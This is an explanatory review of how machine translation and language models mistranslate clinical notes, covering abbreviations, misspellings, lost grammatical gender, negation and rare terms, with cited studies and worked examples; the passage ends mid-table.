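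Specialised models can do well in other languages when someone has built the datasets. Phan and colleagues trained a Vietnamese model on 20 million machine-translated PubMed abstracts. On a test of acronyms in Vietnamese medical text, it had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and completeness) of 89.0 out of 100, against 82.5 for a general Vietnamese model trained partly on news. In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues (2025) used 29,895 discharge summaries to build Malaysia's first model for detecting and resolving clinical abbreviations, which they designed for hospitals with little computing power.

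GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would very likely beat 65% on the German snippets. The newest general model in any of these studies is GPT-5, which was tested on a different task. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could find medical errors that clinically trained annotators had planted in texts, some of them real notes. When the prompt contained only instructions, the models often missed errors in passages with many abbreviations. They handled shorthand better when the prompt also included the ten most similar cases from a training set. This fits the Bayesian account, since similar cases show which senses are usual in notes of that kind.

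### Abbreviation errors without a change of language

A model can make the same errors when it rewrites a note in the same language. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues wanted versions of their psychiatric notes that patients could understand. Once the notes were in English, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2024, rewrite them in plain, sympathetic language. They instructed it to include only what each note explicitly stated. Three psychiatrists then compared the versions.

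Psychiatrists found 134 errors in a sample of 20 notes. Twelve of these (9%) involved abbreviations or medical terms, and they appeared in 10 of the notes. The most common type was speculation, with 55 errors. The psychiatrists' agreement on what counted as an error was below the usual threshold, so the counts are rough. Newer models probably make fewer such errors.

One note recorded a prescription for "Escitalopram 20mg n3". Escitalopram is an antidepressant, and N3 is a standard package size in German pharmacies. In the rewritten note, the patient takes 20 mg three times a day, three times the usual maximum dose. Another rewrite changed outpatient psychotherapy to "physical therapy". The paper's commentary attributes this to the abbreviation "PT", although the printed note spells out "psychotherapy".

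The "n3" error began with an arguably correct translation. The English version kept the code unchanged, and the two reviewers accepted this because German psychiatrists would know what it meant. English has no such code, so the next system to process the note treated it as a dosing instruction. Leaving an abbreviation unchanged is reasonable when a human reader can ask about it, but later software will usually just interpret it.

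Abbreviations are harder to interpret next to numbers, because a bare number beside an unexplained letter could be a dose, a frequency, a quantity or a test result. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested 17 language models on questions about numbers in clinical text and found that abbreviations and missing units could substantially lower their accuracy.

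## Misspelt words

Abbreviations follow conventions that a system can learn, even when they are local. A typing error may be new, so the system has to work out the word from parts of it and from the rest of the sentence. *Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Clinical Free-Text* (Fivez, Šuster and Daelemans, 2017) cites four earlier studies that found error rates in clinical text ranging from 0.1% to 10%.

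### What a wrong letter does to the tokens

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has a single token for a frequent word but none for a misspelt version, which it splits into pieces, as it does a rare abbreviation. *TokSuite* (2025), which compares 14 language models with different tokenizers, shows the pieces that result when "doctor" is mistyped as "doctro".

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
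|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT (an older multilingual model) | doctor | doc + tro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (works on single characters) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

When a model splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", it can connect those pieces to "doctor" only through what it learned from text containing them, so the neighbouring words matter more. In "the doctro prescribed antibiotics", the neighbouring words make the meaning nearly certain, but a five-word line in a clinical note gives much less help.

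The pieces of a misspelt word can also mislead the model. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "youneg", a typo for "young", which is split into "you" and "neg". In a clinical note, "neg" is the usual short form of "negative". Other pieces are so rare that the model has learned little about them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly" typed with an extra "s", which is split into "ass" and "sembly". Byte-pair encoding creates pieces like "sembly" while building longer words, but once the whole word has its own token, the leftover piece hardly ever occurs in training text.

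Cutting a word into pieces does little harm by itself. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that a Qwen 2.5 model's scores on two tests fell by only about 3% when the Chinese text was cut into single characters. But working on single characters doesn't protect a model from wrong letters. In the TokSuite tests, swapped letters and similar slips in simple English questions reduced ByT5's accuracy by 17%, compared with an average of 15% for all 14 models.

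The tokens of misspelt medical words seem to differ greatly from those of the correct spellings. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes an experiment in which Benamar and colleagues compared the tokens of 100 misspelt words from French medical text with those of the correct spellings in two French language models. The average similarity was 39%. It was lower for legal text (19%) and emails (27%). Similarity may be higher for medical words because many are long and rare, so the tokenizer splits them even when they are spelt correctly, and an error changes only some of the pieces.

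As *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out, a model has to learn from examples that the token sequences for a word's different spellings all stand for the same word. The web has plenty of examples of "recieve", but it may have none of a misspelt bone disease.

### Three misspellings in ViMedNLI

Phan and colleagues published three misspelt sentences from ViMedNLI, their Vietnamese benchmark, with the machine's translation of each and the human correction.

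| English source | Intended word | Machine translation, put back into English | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infant was born at herm | term | The baby was born at Herm | Read as a name |
| The patient had an sotesophytes | osteophytes (bony spurs, usually at a joint) | The patient has flu | Replaced by another illness |
| Patient has delerium | delirium (sudden, severe confusion) | The patient has delerium syndrome | Copied, with a word added |

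The first sentence has one wrong letter, "herm" for "term". "Born at" usually comes before a place, so the context supported reading the word as Herm, one of the Channel Islands, and the system capitalised it. An obstetric nurse would have thought of "term" at once, because notes on newborns routinely record whether the pregnancy went to full length. The Vietnamese sentence is grammatical but omits the fact that the baby was not premature.

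"Sotesophytes" is "osteophytes" with the first two letters swapped and an "s" added. Nothing in the misspelt word suggests flu, but the rest of the sentence, "the patient had an", fits almost any illness, so the decoder probably wrote a common one. This is the most dangerous of the three translations because a Vietnamese reader has no reason to doubt that the patient had flu. The human correction is also slightly inaccurate. It uses *viêm xương khớp*, the usual Vietnamese term for osteoarthritis, a disease that often produces osteophytes.

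"Delerium" has a wrong vowel, a mistake people make when they spell by ear. The system left the word unchanged and put *hội chứng* ("syndrome") in front of it. Delirium is a syndrome, so the added word does no harm, and a doctor who knows some English will recognise the rest. But a program that searches Vietnamese records for *mê sảng*, the Vietnamese word for delirium, will miss the patient.

The same kind of misspelling can lead to any of these outcomes. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis (2020) swapped two neighbouring letters in one word at a time in a Latvian sentence about Twitter users who heard some insensitive comments. When they changed *lietotāji* ("users") to *leitotāji*, their system produced "Twitter's lieutenants", probably because the first four letters match *leitnants*, the Latvian for lieutenant. When they changed the same word to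 *liettoāji*, it produced "the Twitter countryside", which is harder to explain. It copied "Twtiter" unchanged, which any reader can correct.

### Errors that produce a real word

A misspelling is a non-word error if it doesn't form a real word, such as "graffe" for "giraffe", and a real-word error if it forms a different real word, such as "there" for "three" (Bravo-Candel, López-Hernández and colleagues, 2021, *Automatic Correction of Real-Word Errors in Spanish Clinical Texts*). Software can find "graffe" by looking it up in a dictionary, but this doesn't work for "there" because the dictionary contains it. Medicine has many such pairs of real words. For example, the ileum is part of the small intestine and the ilium is part of the hip bone, and a spellchecker accepts either in any sentence.

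Real-word errors give the model an ordinary token with the wrong meaning, rather than breaking a word into odd pieces. When researchers changed "week" to "weak" in the TokSuite question "The number of days in a week is", 6 of the 14 models then answered wrongly. These were small models trained for the comparison, and a large current model would be unlikely to make that mistake. It would have far less context to work with if a note mentioned only "pain over ilium". In the Latvian experiment, changing *dzirdot* ("hearing") to *dzidrot* produced a real Latvian verb, which the system faithfully translated as "clarifying".

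In some languages, ordinary typing errors nearly always produce real words. People type Japanese by sound and then choose the characters from a list, so a wrong choice gives a real word with a different meaning, and a dictionary would do little to catch it. *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026) therefore included wrong character choices among the errors planted in 31 Japanese pathology reports to test whether language models could correct them.

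A program can detect a real-word error only from the surrounding words, so it needs data on which words usually appear together in that kind of text. Bravo-Candel and colleagues trained neural networks to correct Spanish sentences containing planted errors. Networks trained on medical texts corrected clinical errors better than networks trained on a much larger amount of Wikipedia text.

### The noisy channel, and why common words win

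Some non-word errors have two plausible corrections. Fivez and colleagues borrow Michael Flor's example of "enemia", which is one letter away from both "anemia" (the American spelling) and "enema". In "iron deficiency due to enemia", the writer meant "anemia", a shortage of red blood cells or haemoglobin. In "fluid injected with enemia", the writer meant "enema", a liquid put into the bowel through the rectum.

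The classic method of correction treats typing as a noisy channel. The writer had a word in mind, the channel distorted it, and the program looks for the word that most probably went in:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; p(\text{typo} \mid c)\, p(c)$$

Here $c$ stands for each candidate correction. The first factor, $p(\text{typo} \mid c)$, is the probability that someone who meant $c$ would type the word on the page. Programs often estimate it from the edit distance, which is the number of letters one must insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one word into the other. The second factor, $p(c)$, is how common the candidate is, usually counted from a large body of text. "Arg max" means the program picks the candidate with the highest product. This is Bayes' rule again, with candidate words in place of the senses of an abbreviation.

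Suppose, for illustration, that "anemia" is nine times as common as "enema" in a hospital's notes. Each word is one edit from "enemia", so $p(\text{typo} \mid c)$ is the same for both, say 0.001. If these are the only candidates, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the products are 0.0009 for "anemia" and 0.0001 for "enema". The program therefore writes "anemia" in both sentences, and the second patient's note wrongly records a blood disorder. This would happen however clearly the sentence described an enema, because the formula doesn't use the surrounding words.

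The program can correct this by adding a third factor for how well each candidate fits the surrounding words. If "fluid injected with" is 50 times as likely before "enema" as before "anemia", the weights become 0.1 × 50 = 5 for "enema" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "anemia". The program now chooses "enema", giving it a probability of about 85%.

Fivez and colleagues built a corrector along these lines. It represents the nine words on either side of the error as a vector and compares it with each candidate's vector. One of their test sentences, from an American intensive care database, describes a patient who is short of breath and "now goint to be intubated". The noisy-channel program changed "goint" to "point", a more frequent word in those notes, while the new program correctly chose "going". A better estimate of $p(\text{typo} \mid c)$ would also have helped. On an English keyboard, "g" is next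 to "t" but far from "p", so a person who means "going" is much more likely to type "goint" than a person who means "point".

Context made little difference overall. On 873 real misspellings from the same database, the new program found the right correction in 88.2% of cases, compared with 62.0% for an existing noisy-channel program for clinical notes and 52.7% for HunSpell, the spellchecker in Chrome and Firefox. But when Fivez and colleagues rebuilt the noisy-channel method with word counts from 425 million words of intensive care notes, instead of the original 107,000 words, it reached 87.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better counts of the words clinicians use, along with some tuning.

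The preference for common words matters most when the right word is rare. In one test, the researchers planted errors in words from cancer notes that were missing from their program's vocabulary. The program that used context corrected 57.0% of them, and the noisy channel corrected 39.7%. The gain was much smaller on real misspellings whose correct form was not among the two most frequent candidates, at only six cases out of 243. The test set also contained only non-word errors, so the figures don't show how well either method handles errors like "ilium", which is a real word.

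Neural translation models favour common words, much as they favour common senses of an abbreviation. Flu, for example, is much more common in general text than osteophytes. When a rare word is misspelt, its letters give only weak evidence of the intended word.

### How typing errors came to look like a serious problem

In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2018) tested translation models with scrambled letters and with real misspellings put into otherwise clean sentences. They collected the misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and the corrected work of language learners. All the models translated much worse, even those that work on single characters. The artificial errors did more damage than the real ones, as later researchers also found in other tasks.

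Adding errors to the training data can help a system translate misspelt text. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on sentences with artificial typing errors raised a German–English system's score from 12.49 to 23.34 BLEU on text with as many real misspellings as the researchers could insert. The method recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the quality lost to misspellings, and changed scores on clean text by less than one point. It made no significant difference to the translation of Reddit posts, probably because slang and odd phrasing cause more errors there than misspellings do. The same may be true of clinical notes.

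Bergmanis and colleagues doubled their training data by adding a corrupted copy of each sentence. Their ordinary systems lost about 2 BLEU points on text with errors, while the systems trained on corrupted text lost about 0.4. Removing the accents from Latvian text, as a hurried writer might, lowered a small ordinary system's score from 21.4 BLEU to 9.3, whereas swapping letters lowered it by only about two points. Training on text without accents brought the score back to 21.2.

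### How newer models cope

By 2024, much larger models had reduced the problem without such special training. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) planted errors in 10% to 100% of the words in a set of edited sentences. They measured quality with COMET, a neural network that scores a translation by comparing it with the source and a human translation. They then fitted a straight line to the losses to estimate how many points a model would lose if every word contained an error. The table shows their results for English into French.

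| System | Score on clean text | Loss with two letters swapped | Loss with a neighbouring key | Loss with a doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (small, one language pair) | 87.7 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 47.4 |
| NLLB (3.3 billion parameters) | 88.1 | 21.8 | 25.1 | 3.6 |
| Tower (7 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 18.7 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The OPUS models, which are small Marian-type systems, were by far the most sensitive to typing errors. On clean text the four systems are about one point apart. If 4% of the words contained swapped letters, which is within the range of estimates for clinical notes, OPUS would lose about 2.8 points and GPT-3.5 about 0.2. A hospital that chooses an OPUS model for privacy can expect misspellings to matter more.

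Model size doesn't fully explain the difference in robustness to misspellings. Of two multilingual models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, one was nearly as fragile as OPUS and the other almost as robust as the larger NLLB. Peters and Martins left the cause open. The tokenizers may play a part, since neighbouring-key errors raised the number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5.

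Peters and Martins also translated social media posts before and after people had cleaned them up, which changed about 7% of the English words. For English into German, the estimated translation quality was lower for the original posts than for the cleaned ones, by 6.5 points with OPUS and 1.2 points with GPT-3.5. So the newer models' advantage also holds for errors that people make themselves, though the posts contained slang too. When NLLB and GPT-3.5 translated misspelt French, their English remained fluent even as the number of errors in the French rose, so a reader can't judge from the style of a translation whether the source was badly typed.

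In the largest recent comparison, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. To imitate human typing errors, their program uses each language's keyboard layout, puts more errors in long words, and swaps letters only when different hands type them. In most of the languages tested, native-level readers found these errors more natural than random ones.

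A Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 35.4 on translation when 10% of the words contained human-like errors, 31.4 at 40% and 29.7 at 70%. With random errors in 70% of the words, it scored 24.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle human-like errors better because their training text contains similar ones. The model's score on mathematical word problems fell much more, from 53.8 at 10% to 38.8 at 70%.

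Larger models' scores usually fell less. Across all the tasks, when 10% of the words had errors, the smallest Gemma model's score fell by 9.9% and the largest's by 3.7%, though the Qwen models showed no such trend. Tuning models to follow instructions raised their scores but did not make them more robust, and neither did giving them more examples in the prompt.

The effect of misspellings depended heavily on the source language. With 10% errors, the Gemma models lost nothing in English, 1.5% in German and 2.8% in French, but 9.7% in Arabic and 11.9% in Russian. Tests on misspelt English can therefore make a model look safer than it is for a Russian hospital. The models also handled errors better when translating out of English than into it, so researchers who translate foreign notes to use English software need the weaker direction.

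Two features of these experiments limit how well their results apply to hospitals. The test sentences are complete and edited, so the model has more context for each misspelt word than it would in a clinical note. Zhao and colleagues also kept all numbers, in digits and in words, free of errors so that their scores would reflect spelling alone. A wrong digit in a dose is always a real-word error, because any string of digits is a valid number.

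The most detailed measurements on clinical text are older. Moradi and colleagues repeated their abbreviation test of ClinicalBERT with typing errors, using the English benchmark that Phan and colleagues later translated. Accuracy fell from 82.35% to between 76% and 77% when they deleted, inserted, repeated, replaced or swapped a letter. It fell to 73.92% when they used common misspellings from a Wikipedia list, slightly lower than with abbreviations. Today's general language models very probably lose less accuracy. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) argues that they handle typing errors better than earlier software but still need careful prompts and added medical knowledge.

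Artificial notes could make a more realistic test, because the researcher has the clean version of every sentence. In *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), the developers added typing errors after clinicians commented on the notes. Their program swaps letters, hits neighbouring keys, drops characters and doubles spaces. It also gives each fictional staff member their own typing error rate, which stays the same throughout a patient's records. If real wards work the same way, errors are concentrated in the notes of a few people, and a patient whose main nurse or doctor types badly will have far more errors in their record than the hospital's average suggests.

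## Missing words, grammar and specialised meanings

Software can mistranslate a clinical note even when every word is spelled correctly and nothing is abbreviated. An English-speaking doctor can understand Marsh and Sager's fragment "Treated for meningitis", but Spanish uses "tratado" for a man and "tratada" for a woman, so the translator has to find the patient's sex elsewhere in the record or guess it. In Polish notes, the endings of ordinary words show the patient's sex, which a correct English translation can leave out.

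### Supplying what the writer left out

Weng, Chung and Szolovits (2019), in *Unsupervised Clinical Language Translation*, tried to turn hospital notes into English that patients can follow. One of their examples begins "On floor pt found to be hypoxic on O2 4LNC", then mentions a chest X-ray "c/w pulm edema" and "she was given 40mg IV x 2, nebs". This means that staff on the ward found the patient had too little oxygen in her blood, although she was already getting four litres a minute through a tube under her nose. The X-ray suggested fluid in her lungs, and she received two 40 mg doses of an unnamed drug into a vein, along with inhaled medicine.

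A Spanish translator must add or choose something at almost every step. The errors in the table are illustrations and don't come from a particular system.

| In the note | What Spanish needs | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| On floor | A word for a hospital ward, such as "planta" in Spain | "En el suelo", which puts the patient on the ground, as if after a fall |
| pt | Usually an article, which shows the patient's sex | "El paciente", a man |
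| found | A verb with a tense | "Se encuentra", which means that the patient is still short of oxygen |
| hypoxic | An ending that agrees with "patient" | "Hipóxico", again a man |
| she was given | Usually the pronoun "le", which is the same for men and women | The only sign of her sex disappears |
| 40mg IV x 2 | Nothing more, although the drug's name is missing | A drug name that the system has guessed |

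A system that reads the whole line can use "she" to choose "la paciente" and "hipóxica". But hospital records often contain line breaks in the middle of sentences. If the break came after the X-ray result, a system that translates line by line would find no clue to the patient's sex in the first half and would probably use the masculine. In the second half, "se le administraron 40 mg" fits a man as well as a woman, so a reader would see no sign of the error in the Spanish.

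Spanish clinicians write in fragments too, so a translator can do the same. "Paciente con hipoxia" ("patient with hypoxia") has no article and no ending that depends on sex, so the translation can leave the patient's sex unstated, as the source does. A system trained on edited prose is more likely to write a full sentence that specifies the patient's sex.

Han and colleagues found this kind of guess in their English–Spanish case reports. For one sentence that didn't indicate the patient's sex, one system wrote "el paciente" and another wrote "la paciente". Gender errors were among the most common in the outputs they sampled. The problem is easier to avoid in English because Spanish has no neutral form as established as the singular "they". When Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite psychiatric notes, they told it to use "they" if the patient's gender was unclear.

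Missing subjects can also shift an action to the wrong person. Japanese writers often omit pronouns, and *Repairing Pronouns in Translation with BERT-Based Post-Editing* (2021) measured the effect on Google Translate. The test used the opening paragraphs of Japanese Wikipedia biographies of people on *Time*'s 2019 list of the 100 most influential, translated into English. Missing pronouns caused 33% of the critical errors and wrong pronouns another 29%. The researchers chose biographies because they are full of pronouns, so these shares are close to a maximum. Google Translate has also changed a great deal since.

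One of the psychiatric notes has a similar problem in English. It says the patient's mother visits "her father or her daily", followed by "difficult for her to set boundaries". The psychiatrist meant that the patient found it difficult, but GPT-3.5 attributed the difficulty to the patient's father. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues found errors of this type in 8 of the 20 notes they counted.

The missing drug name in the hospital line poses a different risk. A doctor would probably assume furosemide, which makes the kidneys remove fluid, because 40 mg into a vein is a usual dose for fluid in the lungs. A faithful translation would leave the drug unnamed. A general language model might add the name, probably correctly, but the translated record would then show a prescription for a drug that the original note did not name.

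Missing words do not always do much harm. Korean sentences often omit the subject. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used a small open model with 7 billion parameters to translate 200 Korean psychiatric interview notes into English. They checked every translation by hand, found an average of 2.12 errors per 250 words, and judged that none would change the diagnostic impression.

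These notes were relatively easy to translate, though. Trainee psychiatrists had written them in a fairly standard style under supervision, and the researchers excluded notes of fewer than 300 tokens, so the model had plenty of context. The diagnostic impression is also a loose test of translation accuracy. One error turned "mother" into "grandmother", which is unlikely to affect a diagnosis of depression but could matter a great deal in a family history of inherited disease.

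### Facts that English grammar drops

*Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (Tworek, Bargieł and colleagues, 2025) uses the medical summaries of 1,679 children with allergic diseases at a Polish rehabilitation hospital. Most of the summaries don't state the child's sex, because the grammar already shows it.

| Polish, male | Polish, female | English for both |
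|---|---|---|
| pacjent | pacjentka | patient |
| był | była | was |
| przyjęty | przyjęta | admitted |

The English sentence "The patient was admitted" doesn't show the patient's sex, whereas a Polish sentence can show that the patient is a girl through the noun, the verb and the participle.

Tworek and colleagues translated the summaries with a language model run on their own computers. They checked 210 of the translations by hand and judged them to be of very high quality. They could give this rating despite the loss of the patient's sex, because "The patient was admitted" is a correct translation of both the masculine and the feminine sentence. A reviewer who compares one sentence at a time finds no error, even though readers can no longer tell whether the patient is a boy or a girl.

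The researchers noticed the loss only when extraction software identified the children's sex less accurately from the English than from the Polish. Some software fills such gaps, as when one model found no mention of sex in a text and entered "F", explaining that this was "the common gender for a 13-year-old". The same could happen if someone translated the English summary into Spanish, because the second system would have to supply a sex.

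A translator can keep the information by writing "girl" or "female patient" for *pacjentka*. A model is unlikely to do this, because English writers rarely mention a patient's sex in every sentence. Losing some grammar can help, however. Polish drug names change their endings with their role in the sentence, and the extraction software recognised them better after translation into English removed the endings.

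### Ages, doses, dates and lists

The Polish summaries also give children's ages in a form rarely used outside medicine. "5 4/12", or "5 i 4/12" with the Polish word for "and", means 5 years and 4 months. A system that reads it as an ordinary fraction gets the right age, since four twelfths of a year is four months. But a system could also mistake 4/12 for a date, drop it and record the child as exactly five, or turn the age into 5.4, which is almost a month too old. Some summaries contain real decimals such as 5.5, so software can't apply one rule to all of them.

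Tworek and colleagues found that language models asked for a child's age often gave only the full years. The average age error for one doctor's summaries grew after translation, and the researchers suspect that the doctor's unusual notation affected the translation. An error of a few months can change what counts as normal development in an infant, though it matters little in a teenager.

Copying the digits unchanged can also cause errors, because countries write dates and numbers differently. In an American record, 11/5/81 is 5 November, but a Spanish reader will read it as 11 May. A German "1.000 mg" is a thousand milligrams, but an English reader will read it as one milligram. In the oxygen example, "x 2" is the number of doses the patient has already had. If a system translated it as "twice a day", a finished treatment would become an instruction to continue.

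Lists cause trouble because the writer leaves out the words that connect the items. One of the psychiatric notes is a bulleted list about a phone call, which records that the patient's family doctor is "going on vacation". GPT-3.5 turned the list into paragraphs and added that the vacation "may impact their ongoing care". The psychiatrist may have thought this but had not written it. The rewritten notes had on average 42% more characters than the originals.

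Researchers sometimes avoid lists. For their examples of professional language, Weng and colleagues used only the two most narrative parts of each discharge summary, because most other parts were lists of jargon. Systems will tend to perform better on such selected text than on the whole record.

### Negation

Clinicians record what a patient doesn't have almost as carefully as what the patient has. They mark absence with "no", "denies", "negative for" and "ruled out", or with a prefix, as in "afebrile" (without fever). *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) sorts the negation errors of neural translation systems into four types, with examples from news. The clinical examples in the table are invented.

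| Type of error | Example from news | What it could do to a note |
|---|---|---|
| The negation disappears | Turkish advice not to run for office became "you're a candidate for state duty" | "No fracture" becomes "Fracture" |
| The meaning is reversed | A request to overturn a "not guilty" verdict became a request to lift a conviction | "Stroke not excluded" becomes "Stroke excluded" |
| The negation applies to the wrong words | "The reason is not the Last Judgment" became "The last judgment is not the reason" | "No new lesions" becomes "No lesions" |
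| The negated thing is mistranslated | "No exchange of personal data" became "no exchange of personnel" | "No pulmonary embolism" becomes "No pulmonary oedema" |

Punctuation usually helps to mark the scope of a negation, meaning the part of the sentence it applies to, but clinical notes often have none. A nurse might type "No fever chills cough x3d". A colleague will understand that the patient has a cough, because clinicians rarely record how long a symptom has been absent. In Spanish, that is "Sin fiebre ni escalofríos, tos desde hace 3 días". If a system applies "no" to the whole list, it writes "Sin fiebre, escalofríos ni tos desde hace 3 días", which means that the patient has been free of all three symptoms for three days. Both Spanish sentences are fluent, and they differ only in the positions of the comma and "ni".

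Translation can also remove an ambiguity in the source's grammar. Hossain and colleagues point out that "not X and Y" can mean "neither X nor Y" or "not both" in English. Hungarian, Russian and Italian allow only the first meaning. A literal Italian translation therefore means that both findings are absent, even if the English writer meant only that they did not occur together.

Hossain and colleagues also compared human raters' scores for translations with and without negation, using the best systems entered in two translation competitions in 2018 and 2019. Sentences with negation scored 69% below the average for all sentences for Turkish into English, and 60% below for Lithuanian into English. These percentages exaggerate the problem because the scores were normalised and many are close to zero. The Turkish figure reflects a fall from 0.045 to 0.014. For Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh into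 English, sentences with negation scored higher than average. Negation clearly made translation harder in some languages, but these figures are a poor guide to how often translations reversed the meaning.

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) cites an earlier test of neural systems that compared correct translations with deliberately altered ones. The systems made more errors when the alteration was a deleted negation. This is consistent with how clinical notes go wrong, since dropping a short "no" can reverse a fragment's meaning and still leave it readable. Standard translation scores may also overlook the error. An article from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, gives the example of "take with food" and "do not take with food", which share most of their words.

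Current systems seem to be better at negation. *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors of several recent systems on 30 German radiology reports. The recurrent errors involved abbreviations, terms, anatomy and diagnoses. Errors of negation or uncertainty were less frequent but still occurred.

Uncertainty needs as much care in translation as negation. Mowery, Velupillai and Chapman (2012), in *Medical diagnosis lost in translation*, studied the two together in English and Swedish clinical texts. In the oxygen example, "c/w" means "consistent with", so the X-ray fits fluid in the lungs but doesn't prove it. Translating "c/w" as "muestra" ("shows") would present a suspicion as a finding.

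### Correct spelling, wrong meaning

Phan and colleagues describe a translation error in an English sentence that was complete and correctly spelt. "The patient had post-term delivery" means that she gave birth late, usually defined as after at least 42 weeks of pregnancy. Their system wrote *sinh non*, a pre-term birth (before 37 weeks), which was corrected to *sinh muộn*, "gave birth late". The error puts the birth at least five weeks too early and implies different risks for mother and baby.

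As with abbreviations, the system probably favoured the more common meaning, because medical texts discuss premature birth far more often than late birth. "Post-term delivery" and "pre-term delivery" also appear in similar sentences and differ only in their prefix. The system translated another correctly spelt phrase, "Narrowing of the vessels", as *Thu hẹp các*, omitting the word for "vessels". Phan and colleagues note that this has no meaning in Vietnamese, so a reader would at least notice the gap.

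Translation systems can similarly mistake rare terms for the names of common diseases. In the main part of their study, Seibold and colleagues used DeepL in January 2026 to translate 310 German radiology reports from 2025 into English. Eight radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. In one serious error, DeepL translated "Mehrsklerosierung" as "multiple sclerosis". The German word describes increased hardening, typically of bone, while the disease is called *Multiple Sklerose* in German. Someone reading the English would conclude that the patient had a chronic disease of the nervous system.

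DeepL also translated changes in the white matter of the brain as medullary changes. The usual German term for white matter is *Marklager*, and *Mark* alone can mean marrow or medulla, so the system may have translated only part of the compound. In a third report, a joint between two bones of a finger or toe was translated as the joint at the base of a toe.

Systems can also confuse a word's everyday and clinical senses, as with "floor" in the oxygen example. Han and colleagues describe a milder case, in which one system used "fuertes" ("strong") where "severas" ("severe") was more accurate. GPT-3.5 made a less obvious error when it rewrote "No suicidality" as a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts". Psychiatrists use "suicidality" for thoughts, intentions and behaviour, so the new sentence leaves out intentions and behaviour, which the doctor had also ruled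 out.

Literal translation also causes errors when a phrase is a fixed term. Radiologists use "tree-in-bud" for small branching spots on a chest scan that look like a budding twig. Radiologists in Japan always keep the English term, but in *Blinded Radiologist and LLM-Based Evaluation of LLM-Generated Japanese Translations of Chest CT*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had translated it into Japanese as something like "budding tree-like appearance". The model also turned "sequela fibrotic changes", meaning scarring left by an earlier illness, into something like "prognostic symptom", which suggests a sign of what is to come.

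Such errors occurred in translations that were good overall. Two radiologists, who did not know which version was which, compared DeepSeek's translations of 150 reports with versions that doctors had corrected by hand. On terminology, the first rated the two equal in 59% of reports and preferred DeepSeek's slightly more often in the rest. The second rated them equal in 51% and preferred the corrected version in 35%. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can AI-generated translations be trusted for reports?* describes a recent German study with similar results, in which GPT-4o performed well at translating radiology reports into four languages. Its most common errors were untranslated abbreviations and literal translations.

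### Rare terms and broken sentences

Older neural systems had a fixed vocabulary and replaced any word outside it with a single "unknown" symbol. Li, Wang and Yu (2025), in *A New NMT Model for Translating Clinical Texts from English to Spanish*, report that 25.6% of the words in their hospital notes were outside the vocabulary. Their system, NOOV (for "no out-of-vocabulary"), uses two dictionaries to handle such words.

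Li and colleagues posted the paper in August 2025, but NOOV is an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. Newer designs had largely replaced LSTMs in translation by the end of the 2010s. NOOV's medical dictionary comes from a 2017 edition of the UMLS, a large collection of medical terminologies. The results therefore reflect the technology of that period and give little indication of current systems' error rates.

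The first dictionary contains word pairs that a program learned from translated sentences, each with a probability. At every step, NOOV combines the decoder's probability for a Spanish word with the dictionary's:

$$\text{score}(w) = 0.8 \times p_{\text{decoder}}(w) + 0.2 \times p_{\text{dictionary}}(w)$$

Suppose the next English word is "polyuria", the passing of too much urine. With made-up numbers, the decoder gives "poliuria" a probability of only 0.05, because the word was rare in its training data, and gives "dolor" ("pain") 0.15. The dictionary gives "poliuria" 0.9 and "dolor" 0. With a weight of 0.8 on the decoder and 0.2 on the dictionary, "poliuria" scores 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22 and "dolor" scores 0.12, so the system chooses "poliuria". The system uses the second dictionary, which has 465,256 pairs of words and phrases from the UMLS, when it is about to write the same word twice, a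 common fault of such networks.

To test NOOV, a professional translator spent over 1,000 hours, including back-translation, on 3,020 sentences from 57 discharge summaries of patients with type 2 diabetes. Li and colleagues trained NOOV and two comparison systems on 115,303 sentence pairs from MedlinePlus, a public health information site, with and without 2,171 pairs from the discharge summaries.

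| System | BLEU on MedlinePlus, trained on MedlinePlus only | BLEU on notes, trained on MedlinePlus only | BLEU on notes, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
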